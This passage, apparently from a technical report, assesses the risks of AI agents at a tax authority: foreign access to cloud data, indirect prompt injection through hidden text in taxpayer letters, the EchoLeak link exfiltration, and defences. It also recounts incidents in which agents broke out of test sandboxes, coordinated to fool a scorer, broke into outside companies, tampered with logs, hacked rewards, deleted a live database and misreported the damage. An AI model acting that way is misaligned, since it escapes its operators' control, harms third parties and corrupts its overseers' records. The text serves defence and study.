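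These replies are reassuring about the past and suggest that the risk to a typical tax file is low. They don't show what would happen in a serious dispute between the two governments, which a sovereign system is supposed to withstand. Providers may also be unable to discuss some orders because courts can impose secrecy.

European law, by contrast, restricts foreign governments' access to data. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises a foreign order to transfer personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, although the transfer may have other legal grounds. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take steps against foreign government access to non-personal data if that access would conflict with EU or national law. Neither can stop a US court from issuing an order, so a provider that operates in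 both the US and the EU may have to break one jurisdiction's law to comply with the other's.

The European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for its own tender, worth up to €180 million. The framework scores a service on eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, day-to-day operation and the supply chain, and assigns levels from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full control within the EU). It is a purchasing standard and doesn't bind a national tax authority, but the authority could use its questions, especially those about who operates the service and whether it could continue without foreign support.

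### Keys that the customer holds

Providers usually respond to fears about foreign orders by letting customers hold the encryption keys. The authority keeps a master key in a hardware device in its own building, and the cloud stores the records only in encrypted form. Each batch of records has its own data key, which the cloud also stores encrypted.

1. A cloud server that needs a taxpayer's record sends the encrypted data key to the authority's device.
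2. The device checks the request, decrypts the data key and sends it back.
3. The server uses it to decrypt the record, then passes the record to the model.

If a provider is ordered to hand over stored records, it can produce only encrypted data as long as the master key stays outside its systems. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt the data they hold. In a weaker version, the customer creates the key but uploads it to the provider's key service, which can then decrypt the records.

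The protection ends at step 3 because the server has to decrypt records to use them, as it does the weights. Anyone with full control of the server could then read the records. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. Confidential computing reduces this risk but is open to the physical attacks described earlier.

How much a customer-held key helps therefore depends on how often the system uses the data. Staff might open an archive of old assessments for one week a year, so the authority could refuse all requests for its keys for the rest of the year. The retrieval store is in use all day, and its search index has to stay readable in memory throughout, so the authority still relies on the provider's honesty for the records people use most.

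Holding the keys also creates risks. The service stops if the authority's device fails, and the data cannot be recovered if the authority loses the master key and every backup of it.

### The power to switch a service off

A supplier may also stop serving a customer, which no encryption key can prevent. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara said it lost access to its own data as well as its software, although it had paid for its licences. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. An American company had cut off an Indian one because of European rules, so a customer has to consider the law of every place where its supplier does business.

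A better-known case is disputed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended services to the court. Both accounts could be true if only one person lost access. Microsoft had promised European governments a few weeks earlier that it would contest any order to suspend their cloud services, in court if necessary. That promise is useful, but Microsoft could still lose the challenge.

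An operator that runs the system on its own premises is safer from this risk, but not completely safe, because some software checks its licence over the internet and stops working if the supplier's server doesn't respond. The authority should look for such checks before it signs a contract, and test whether the system still runs without an outside connection.

If the authority used a sovereign cloud and the supplier cut it off, it could run the same open-weight model file on anyone else's hardware. But downloading a 40-terabyte retrieval store at 1 gigabit per second would take 3.7 days, and the supplier might not allow it. The authority therefore needs to keep a current copy of the data elsewhere before it is cut off.

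It also needs processors to run the model, which can take months to buy. If the authority puts the chance of a cut-off at 1 percent a year and the cost at 40 million, the expected loss is 0.4 million a year. A full standby system at 3 million a year would pay for itself only if the chance were above 7.5 percent. A few processors that could run a smaller model for the most urgent cases might cost 0.3 million a year. They would have to prevent three-quarters of the loss to break even, and the only way for the authority to judge whether they would is to work for a day without the main system.

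## Agents misled by instructions hidden in data

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can reach, but an outsider may still influence how the agent uses those permissions. Prompt injection is input text that a model follows as an instruction, although its operator did not intend it as one. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts this text in a document, email or web page that an agent will read while working for somebody else. Attackers can easily reach a tax authority this way because it has to open letters from anyone.

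### Why a model confuses the two

A model receives its system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, identifies this shared channel as the root cause of agents being misled by instructions hidden in data. An application can put markers around a document and add a note telling the model to treat the text between them only as data. But the markers and the note are also text in the same sequence, and the model may not follow them.

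Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker typed a database command into a web form, for example in the name field, and the database ran it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the command before adding the user's text, so the database can't mistake the text for a command.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this solution doesn't work for language models. SQL's grammar lets software separate commands from values, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models separate instructions from data.

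Some instructions in documents are legitimate. If a bakery's accountant writes "please send your reply to our new office", the bakery's agent should probably take the request into account.

### From a letter to a changed bank account

Suppose a criminal who knows about the bakery's stalled refund sends the tax authority a letter in the bakery's name. The letter looks like a polite enquiry but also contains a paragraph in white text on the white page.

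1. The authority's software converts the letter to plain text. This removes the colours, so the hidden paragraph now looks like the rest.
2. A case officer asks the agent to read the bakery's new letter and move the case along.
3. The application combines the system prompt, the officer's request and the letter into one input. The hidden paragraph, worded like an office procedure, says that the refund must go to a different bank account.
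4. The model treats this as part of its task and calls the tool that updates the case.
5. The officer is handling this case, so the token service has issued a valid token for it. The case system accepts the change.
6. The agent tells the officer that the refund is ready to pay and doesn't mention the new account.

This is another confused deputy, but the improper request comes from a document instead of a user. Limiting the token to one case protects every other taxpayer, but it doesn't stop the criminal, who was targeting only this case. The log is also misleading, because it records the change under the name of an officer who never asked for it.

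The criminal may not need a hidden instruction. *SPA* points out that an agent can follow exactly the steps its user intended and still send money to an account the attacker chose. If the officer asks the agent to update the bakery's details from the letter, a false account number in plain view is enough, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not catch it.

### EchoLeak and the missing boundary

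The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was delivered by email, evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, then got around the software that removes links from answers (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*). Willison (2025) describes how attacks of this kind use links to send out data. They put private information into a web address on the attacker's server, which records it when a person or program opens the link.

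*PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), a Positive Technologies database entry, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and attributes it to a lack of isolation between trust boundaries. A stranger's email and the employee's private files reached the same model, which could also produce output that left the company. The two filters were meant to compensate for this, but the attacker needed only one message that passed both.

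Researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence of malicious use and noted that customers didn't have to do anything. The operator of a sovereign system would have had to find and repair such a flaw itself.

Known attacks remain fairly rare. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP still ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks for language models. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now building tools to attack agents this way. Because there are so few incidents, operators have to estimate the likelihood of an attack mainly from tests.

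### How often hijacking succeeds

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an early set of tests on agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. The best of the new attacks that testers designed for this model worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they were not designed for.

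In a later public competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a stranger hiding instructions in a message to a tax office would probably succeed less often.

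Newer models resist these attacks better. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports a further improvement on an external test. In October, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13 percent against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), which means about one attack in 35 worked.

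A score of zero in 129 scenarios is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.3 percent. Attack success also depends heavily on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7 percent of the time in coding, but about 31 percent in a browser without Anthropic's safeguards. PromptArmor's office-work benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, although PromptArmor sells security services.

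Most of the reassuring figures come from closed models that the tax authority can't run on its own machines. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 2.5 percent worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 percent on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. A newer open-weight model may resist these attacks much better, but the authority would have to test it. The organisers have published their test kit, along with 95 attacks that worked on Qwen.

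### Why a low rate per attempt is not enough

An attacker who fails can send another letter. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1 percent per attempt, the chance over 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. Cutting the rate to 0.1 percent still leaves a chance of about 18 percent over the same 200 attempts.

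Success rates in tests rise more slowly than the formula predicts because real attempts are not independent. On some tasks every variation of an attack fails, while on others an attack succeeds quickly. The figures below for Opus 4.5 come from Narisetty and colleagues, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

| Model and task | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
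| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |

The formula therefore overestimates the risk from repeated attacks on one task, but it can underestimate the risk to an organisation. Attackers who download the authority's base model can fail a thousand times unseen, then post only the version that works and reuse it. In the competition, at least half of the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again when the researchers reran them. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

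Suppose the authority receives 2 million documents a year and one in 10,000 contains hidden instructions. If each of those 200 attempts has a 1 percent chance of success, about two would succeed. If each success diverts a refund of 15,000, the expected loss is 30,000 a year. But a criminal who has a paragraph that works half the time could send it in 1,000 letters within a week and divert 7.5 million. The register should have a separate row for this mass attack, because an average over unrelated attempts would hide the risk.

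### Training, filters and approval

Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text in documents. The falling success rates of attacks suggest that this training helps, but it does not guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Published defences have often looked strong only because their developers tested them on old attacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, got past twelve recent defences. According to Narisetty and colleagues, most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

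More training examples don't necessarily protect agents from hidden instructions. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack reworded thousands of times.

Filters inspect text before the model reads it, or check what the model is about to do. They can help a lot, but an operator can't assume that a given filter will. In browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0 percent for the model alone, 7.6 percent with its old safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector that scored perfectly on standard tests but missed 69 percent of attacks on another set, and all of them after a trivial change. An injection can also mislead a filter that is itself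 a language model.

Human approval works only if the person sees what is about to happen. Depending on the model, roughly a quarter to a half of the hijacked agents in the competition gave their users an account of their work that showed no sign of the attack. An officer who relies on such an account could approve the attacker's change without knowing it. The case system, rather than the agent, should show the officer the old and new account numbers and the source of the new one.

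Staff could check every change of bank account, though checking every action would overwhelm them. If 40,000 taxpayers change accounts each year, staff would have 160 changes to check per working day. A five-minute call to each taxpayer, using the phone number already on file, would take about 13 hours a day in total, or the work of roughly two full-time employees.

### Keeping the plan away from the data

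Another approach is to limit what an attacker can achieve if the model reading a document is deceived. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning the task from reading the document. Suppose the officer asks the agent to record the date the bakery says it bought its new oven.

1. A planning model sees only the officer's request. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, finds the date and saves it to the case.
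2. A second model reads the letter and returns the date. It has no tools, so the hidden paragraph can make it return a wrong date but can't add a step to the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its origin. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the software checks these labels before each tool call.
4. The authority's rules allow a date from a letter to go into the purchase-date field. They don't allow an account number from a letter to go into the payment field.

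Step 4 also stops the attack that uses a false account number and no hidden instruction. A sandbox could not do this reliably. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message.

Another design, Progent, checks every tool call against rules on which tools and arguments are allowed, and developers can add it to an existing agent. *Trident* (2026) uses one model to plan, a second to read untrusted text and a third to write the security policy from trusted inputs. It is meant for tasks where the next step has to depend on a document's contents.

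| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None of the kinds it is meant to stop | 77% under attack, against 84% without the defence | About 2.8 times as many tokens |
| Progent | 4.2%, against 25.8% without it | 27%, against 45% without it | About 15 times as many model calls |
| *Trident* | None in tests with human approval | 54–74% under attack | – |

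The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which design is best. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company building similar tools, ran the Progent test on a small model with 7 billion parameters. Progent's results also varied by task. In the simulated bank, the closest match to a refund system, attacks fell from 19.0 to 1.9 percent and the agent completed as many tasks as before. The loss of usefulness came from messaging and office work.

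Progent also withstood an attack designed specifically to defeat it, which succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, though the researchers warn that the attack may have been weak. Nobody has yet tested these designs as thoroughly as the twelve defences that failed. There are good reasons to expect them to do better, since ordinary software enforces a rule whatever text an attacker writes, but the rules can still be wrong or incomplete.

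Loss of usefulness is hardest to avoid when a document has to influence the agent's decisions. For example, an officer may want the agent to read a letter and open an appeal if the taxpayer asks for one, but a strict separation blocks this. *ROPE* (2026) reports that, under one defence with a fixed line between trusted and untrusted sources, an agent failed two-thirds of the tasks it could complete undefended. *ROPE* instead lets the user's request determine which values may come from which source.

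*Trident* limits the influence of untrusted text by measuring it. The planner can ask only questions with a limited set of answers, such as whether the letter requests an appeal, and a monitor counts how much information the answers carry. If the total budget is five bits, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2^5, or 32, courses of action, and every action must still comply with the policy. This is a mathematical limit, but one of the 32 could be to open an appeal that the taxpayer never wanted.

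None of these designs protects the officer from a misleading summary, a problem the CaMeL paper excludes from its goals. An answer about a taxpayer should therefore link to the passage it relies on, so that the officer can check the original before making a decision. The paper also shows that information can leak indirectly, for example through whether a step produces an error.

### Dividing the powers at the tax authority

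An operator can use Willison's "lethal trifecta" as a simple test before choosing any product. An agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft through injection. Copilot had all three when researchers found the EchoLeak vulnerability in it.

A tax authority needs a stricter version, because changing a bank account does harm without revealing anything. The rule should therefore cover actions as well as outgoing messages. No agent should combine untrusted text and private data with the power to act or send anything outside, and an agent that reads untrusted text should not be able to act on payments, even if it has no access to private data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) helps in applying the rule by separating what can reach the agent from what the agent can reach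 afterwards.

The agent in the bakery example fails this test because it reads taxpayers' letters, searches confidential records and updates cases. The authority could divide this work among four agents.

| Agent | Untrusted text | Private data | Power to act or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Letters and filings | The case in question | None; it answers the officer or fills in a fixed form |
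| Case agent | None; it sees only the officer's request and checked form fields | The officer's caseload | Changes a case's status, but not payment details |
| Reply writer | The letter it is answering | The case in question | None; an officer reads and sends the draft |
| Legal researcher | Public web pages | None | Searches the web |

The reader's form must have narrow fields, such as a date, an amount or a choice from a list. A box for general remarks would let the hidden paragraph reach the case agent. The case agent also can't search the retrieval store freely, because the store contains text that taxpayers wrote. The legal researcher must not receive the officer's notes on a case, since it could send them out in a search query.

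This makes the system less convenient. An officer could previously ask in one sentence why the bakery's refund had stalled and tell the agent to move the case along. Now the reader explains the delay, and the officer decides what to do and gives the case agent a separate order. If the extra step adds 30 seconds to each of 20 daily tasks, each officer loses ten minutes a day. The authority could save some of that time by letting the reader's form trigger harmless changes, such as marking a letter as received.

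Bank details should change only through the taxpayer's online account, after a login and the phone call. With this rule, the criminal's paragraph could still make the reader give a wrong explanation, but no agent could redirect the refund.

Later changes can undo this arrangement, for example if a developer gives the reader a tool to save officers time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends running injection tests automatically because filters, prompts and tools keep changing. The authority could put harmless hidden instructions in letters from invented taxpayers and raise an alarm if any agent follows them.

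## Agents that exceed their limits without an attacker

An agent can do serious damage even if nobody has hidden an instruction in its documents. In a control incident, such as the 20 accidental visa applications, an agent breaks its operator's limits in a significant way without anyone telling it to. NIST, NSA and CISA count implied limits as well as written ones. The action doesn't have to involve hacking, so an unauthorised payment could qualify. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not.

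The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research group that tests AI models, has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The tax authority can't estimate how often to expect such cases from this figure, because it is a count without a rate. The best-documented cases are more useful because they show which barriers fail.

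### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task required an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

1. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. Agents with these tasks looked for another way to pass.
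2. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they all installed software from one internal package server. They found a way to leave each other messages on it, and a flaw in it let them reach the internet.
3. From 8 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to fool the test's automatic scorer.
4. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed, and agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers before it locked them out on 13 July.

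OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had warnings. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alarm to agents misusing the package server but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new way out the next day, which OpenAI did not notice until another alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

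In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The first account seems more convincing, since many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task, and joined partly to help the other agents.

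The agents did not need the attack even to cheat, because within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret strings. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the strings, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI agents to read most of the records. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably. The sequence of events is well supported because OpenAI and Hugging Face found matching evidence, but the account of motive is less certain.

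### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests, where it found four incidents. In each, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked it to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. A misconfiguration had left internet access on, and no prompt specified which systems were off limits.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database.
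- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three incidents and described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, which it had based too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

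Anthropic had revised its view after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record with the evidence edited. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous proof stopped it. Fresh copies of the model, shown single results from the incident without the history, were also much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

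This is stronger evidence of motive than written reasoning, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect on behaviour. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its second verdict was harsher than its first, and it has given METR access for an independent investigation.

### A cryptocurrency miner and a deleted database

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent that used its training servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. Its developers were training it by trial and error on tasks such as programming when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the servers. They first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the alarms coincided with periods when the agent was running code.

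Neither action was part of the agent's assigned tasks or needed to complete them. The sandbox had failed to confine the agent, and the firewall detected the activity only because it was configured to monitor outgoing traffic. The matching times are good evidence that the agent was responsible, but they don't explain why it acted this way. The developers call the behaviour a side effect of training, which is plausible but unproven.

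Control incidents can happen in ordinary business use, not just during hacking tests or model training. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him the data could not be recovered, but he was able to recover it.

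Lemkin's ban was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still delete the database. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible excuse for almost anything. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which works whatever the cause was.

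### Three causes

| Case | Mistaken belief about the setting | Reckless pursuit of the task | Excess permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents | Minor; they knew the attack was outside their task | Strong | A shared server that could reach the internet |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Partial; it explained away signs that the systems were real | Strong | An open internet connection |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Partial; it knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target | Moderate | An open internet connection |
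| Anthropic's research model | Strong, until it realised its mistake | Moderate; it carried on in most reruns | An open internet connection |
| Mining agent | No evidence | Unclear; mining didn't help with the task | Outgoing connections |
| Replit agent | Unclear | Unclear | Power to delete live data |

Accurate instructions can correct an agent's mistaken belief, but they help some models more than others. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, but the clues had little effect on Mythos 5. The model that filed the visa applications may also have misunderstood its setting, and a plain statement of which website it could use might have prevented that.

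Recklessness is harder to fix because training can reward it. OpenAI found a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received full credit. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. An operator that downloads a finished model can't undo this training, so it can only test the model and choose another if the results are bad.

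Every case in the table involved more access than the task required, and access is the cause that an operator controls most directly. Sources disagree about how much restricting it would help. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The OpenAI incident supports the second view, since the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. Sometimes the access is also intentional. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had chosen to give it internet access.

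The first view is closer to the truth for the tax authority. Its agents need to reach a handful of internal systems, and its 100-billion-parameter model is probably much worse at finding unknown flaws than the models in these tests. But the Replit agent didn't need any such skill, because it already had permission to delete the database.

### How far the tests apply to a tax office

Most of these agents were instructed to attack something, and they ran without the usual safeguards. They also had a lot of time. The Claude runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. An agent that updates a refund in two minutes has no instructions to attack anything and much less time to work.

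Ordinary safeguards can make agents much less likely to exceed their limits. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the company's standard instructions and software. Anthropic says that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

Customers of either company get these protections with the service, but the tax authority gets only a file of weights, so its agents start out closer to the laboratory conditions than a cloud customer's do. The authority can write its own instructions and have a second model review risky actions, but OpenAI's result may not hold for a different model with different instructions.

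No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is the finding most likely to carry over to tax offices, which also produce impossible tasks, for example when an officer asks an agent to match a payment to a record that no longer exists.

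Suppose the authority's agents attempt 60,000 changes a day and are unable to complete 1 in every 1,000 as asked. That is 60 cases a day, or 15,000 in a year of 250 working days. If an agent exceeds its limits in only 1 of every 5,000 such cases, the authority will have three incidents a year. The 1-in-5,000 rate is invented, but the authority can estimate its own by giving agents impossible tasks in a sandbox.

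Newer models may do better. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure may overstate how often they would harm a real target.

The mining case applies only to operators that train agents by trial and error. The authority fine-tunes its model on old case files, and the model doesn't run programs during this training. If that changes, the training machines will need the same limits as the live agents.

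### Preparing for an incident

The agencies' guidance contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used for AI tests. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

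Preparation starts with technical controls. The authority should run any agent that executes code in a fresh virtual machine and delete it after the task. Its test sandbox should contain invented taxpayer records and have no connection to the live case system. Before each round of tests, an engineer should try to reach the live system and an outside website from inside the sandbox. A check like this could have exposed Anthropic's misconfiguration within minutes.

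The agencies recommend limiting agents to a list of approved network addresses and sending that traffic through a monitored gateway. The authority also has to check what each approved service can reach, because OpenAI's agents escaped through one. The authority's internal mirror of software packages is the most likely weak point. If the mirror fetched missing packages from the internet on request, it would resemble the server that OpenAI's agents exploited. Agents should have read-only access to the mirror so they can't use it to pass messages.

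Instructions should state which systems an agent may use and what it should do if it can't finish a case. The agent also needs a tool that returns the case to the officer with a reason. Managers should count a returned case as an acceptable result, because a team judged on completed cases will be tempted to discourage returns.

A person should approve any action that the authority can't undo, and the case system should enforce this, since Lemkin's written ban was not enough. Making the action reversible often takes less effort. A "deleted" record could disappear from view at once but stay in the database for 30 days, and refunds could wait overnight before payment. Officers would then need to approve only a few actions, such as sending letters to taxpayers and changing many cases at once. The 30-day delay conflicts with a legal duty to erase some records promptly, so those deletions would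 still need a person's approval.

To prepare people, the agencies also recommend a severity scale, drills, and a channel through which outsiders can report a misbehaving agent. At the authority, a blocked attempt to open a forbidden file might rate a 1, a wrong change to one case might rate a 2, and harm to many taxpayers or another organisation might rate a 3. Everyone on duty should know who can order a shutdown at each level. Staff should practise a shutdown on a quiet evening and time it.

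### Detecting and stopping it

The next two practices are monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. Warning signs at the authority include a blocked connection, a task that runs far longer than usual and a change to a case that no officer asked about. Staff can test the alarms by running a harmless program that deliberately breaks a rule. Monitoring can miss misconduct, so the limits on access have to hold even when no alarm sounds.

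An alarm is useless if nobody acts on it, as OpenAI's experience on 27 June shows. The authority could require staff to pause an agent if they can't explain its behaviour within ten minutes, and to investigate afterwards. At 60,000 changes in an eight-hour day, a fault in all the agents would affect about 1,250 cases in those ten minutes, compared with 480,000 over the eight working days between the OpenAI agents' escape and the alarm on 19 July. False alarms will sometimes delay refunds, but this is tolerable outside filing week.

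The response stage begins with preserving evidence. The case system and the network gateway should write the logs and send them to a separate machine where agents have no account, because agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with records of their own work. Staff should also copy a suspect virtual machine before deleting it, so they need to be able to turn off the automatic deletion after each task.

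The remaining response practice is to mitigate and shut down the activity. The authority could do this in four steps.

1. The case system rejects all requests from the affected agent. This takes effect at once, whereas tokens that the agent already holds could work for up to ten minutes.
2. The token service stops issuing new tokens to it.
3. Engineers disconnect its virtual machine from the network, copy the machine and then stop it.
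4. If the agent could have reached the token service, they replace the service's signing key.

OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, but agents later obtained the key that its package server used to sign credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate test recovered key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials. OpenAI also found another copy from the research model's family still running on 29 July, six days after it had reported that all copies were shut down. An up-to-date list of every running copy would make a shutdown faster and more certain.

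Switching everything off is simple but can do more harm than the incident. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend more than they need to. The authority has divided its work among four agents, so it can stop the case agent while officers keep using the reader agent, which can't change anything. This is safe only if the two agents use separate machine accounts.

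### Restarting and reporting

The recovery practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is an example of what to avoid, because the company had repaired the known flaw but the impossible tasks remained and the agents could still communicate through the package server.

Before a restart, the authority should repeat the task that caused the incident many times in a sandbox, because one good run proves little. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack during the real incident but continued it in most of the reruns. Even after 300 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as about 1 percent, so the authority should restart with a few officers and a low limit on changes.

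The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. For the authority, affected parties include any taxpayer whose case an agent changed and any outside organisation an agent contacted. They may not know about the incident. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected the intrusion. Legal deadlines for notifying the government belong in the register, with a named person responsible for each.

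Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The authority could become a victim if another organisation's agent broke into its systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. That risk needs its own row in the register, though the authority already needs most of the same defences against criminals.

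Public reports can embarrass an organisation and may reveal weaknesses that it hasn't repaired, so the authority should publish after the repair and leave out technical details that would help an attacker. Publishing mainly benefits other operators. For example, Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems since January, but the company looked for such incidents only after OpenAI published a report of its own.

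## Misuse by people who can reach the model

A model can also cause harm by doing what its user asks. The user may be an employee with a valid login, an outsider with a stolen account, or someone running their own copy with the safeguards removed.

### Three ways in

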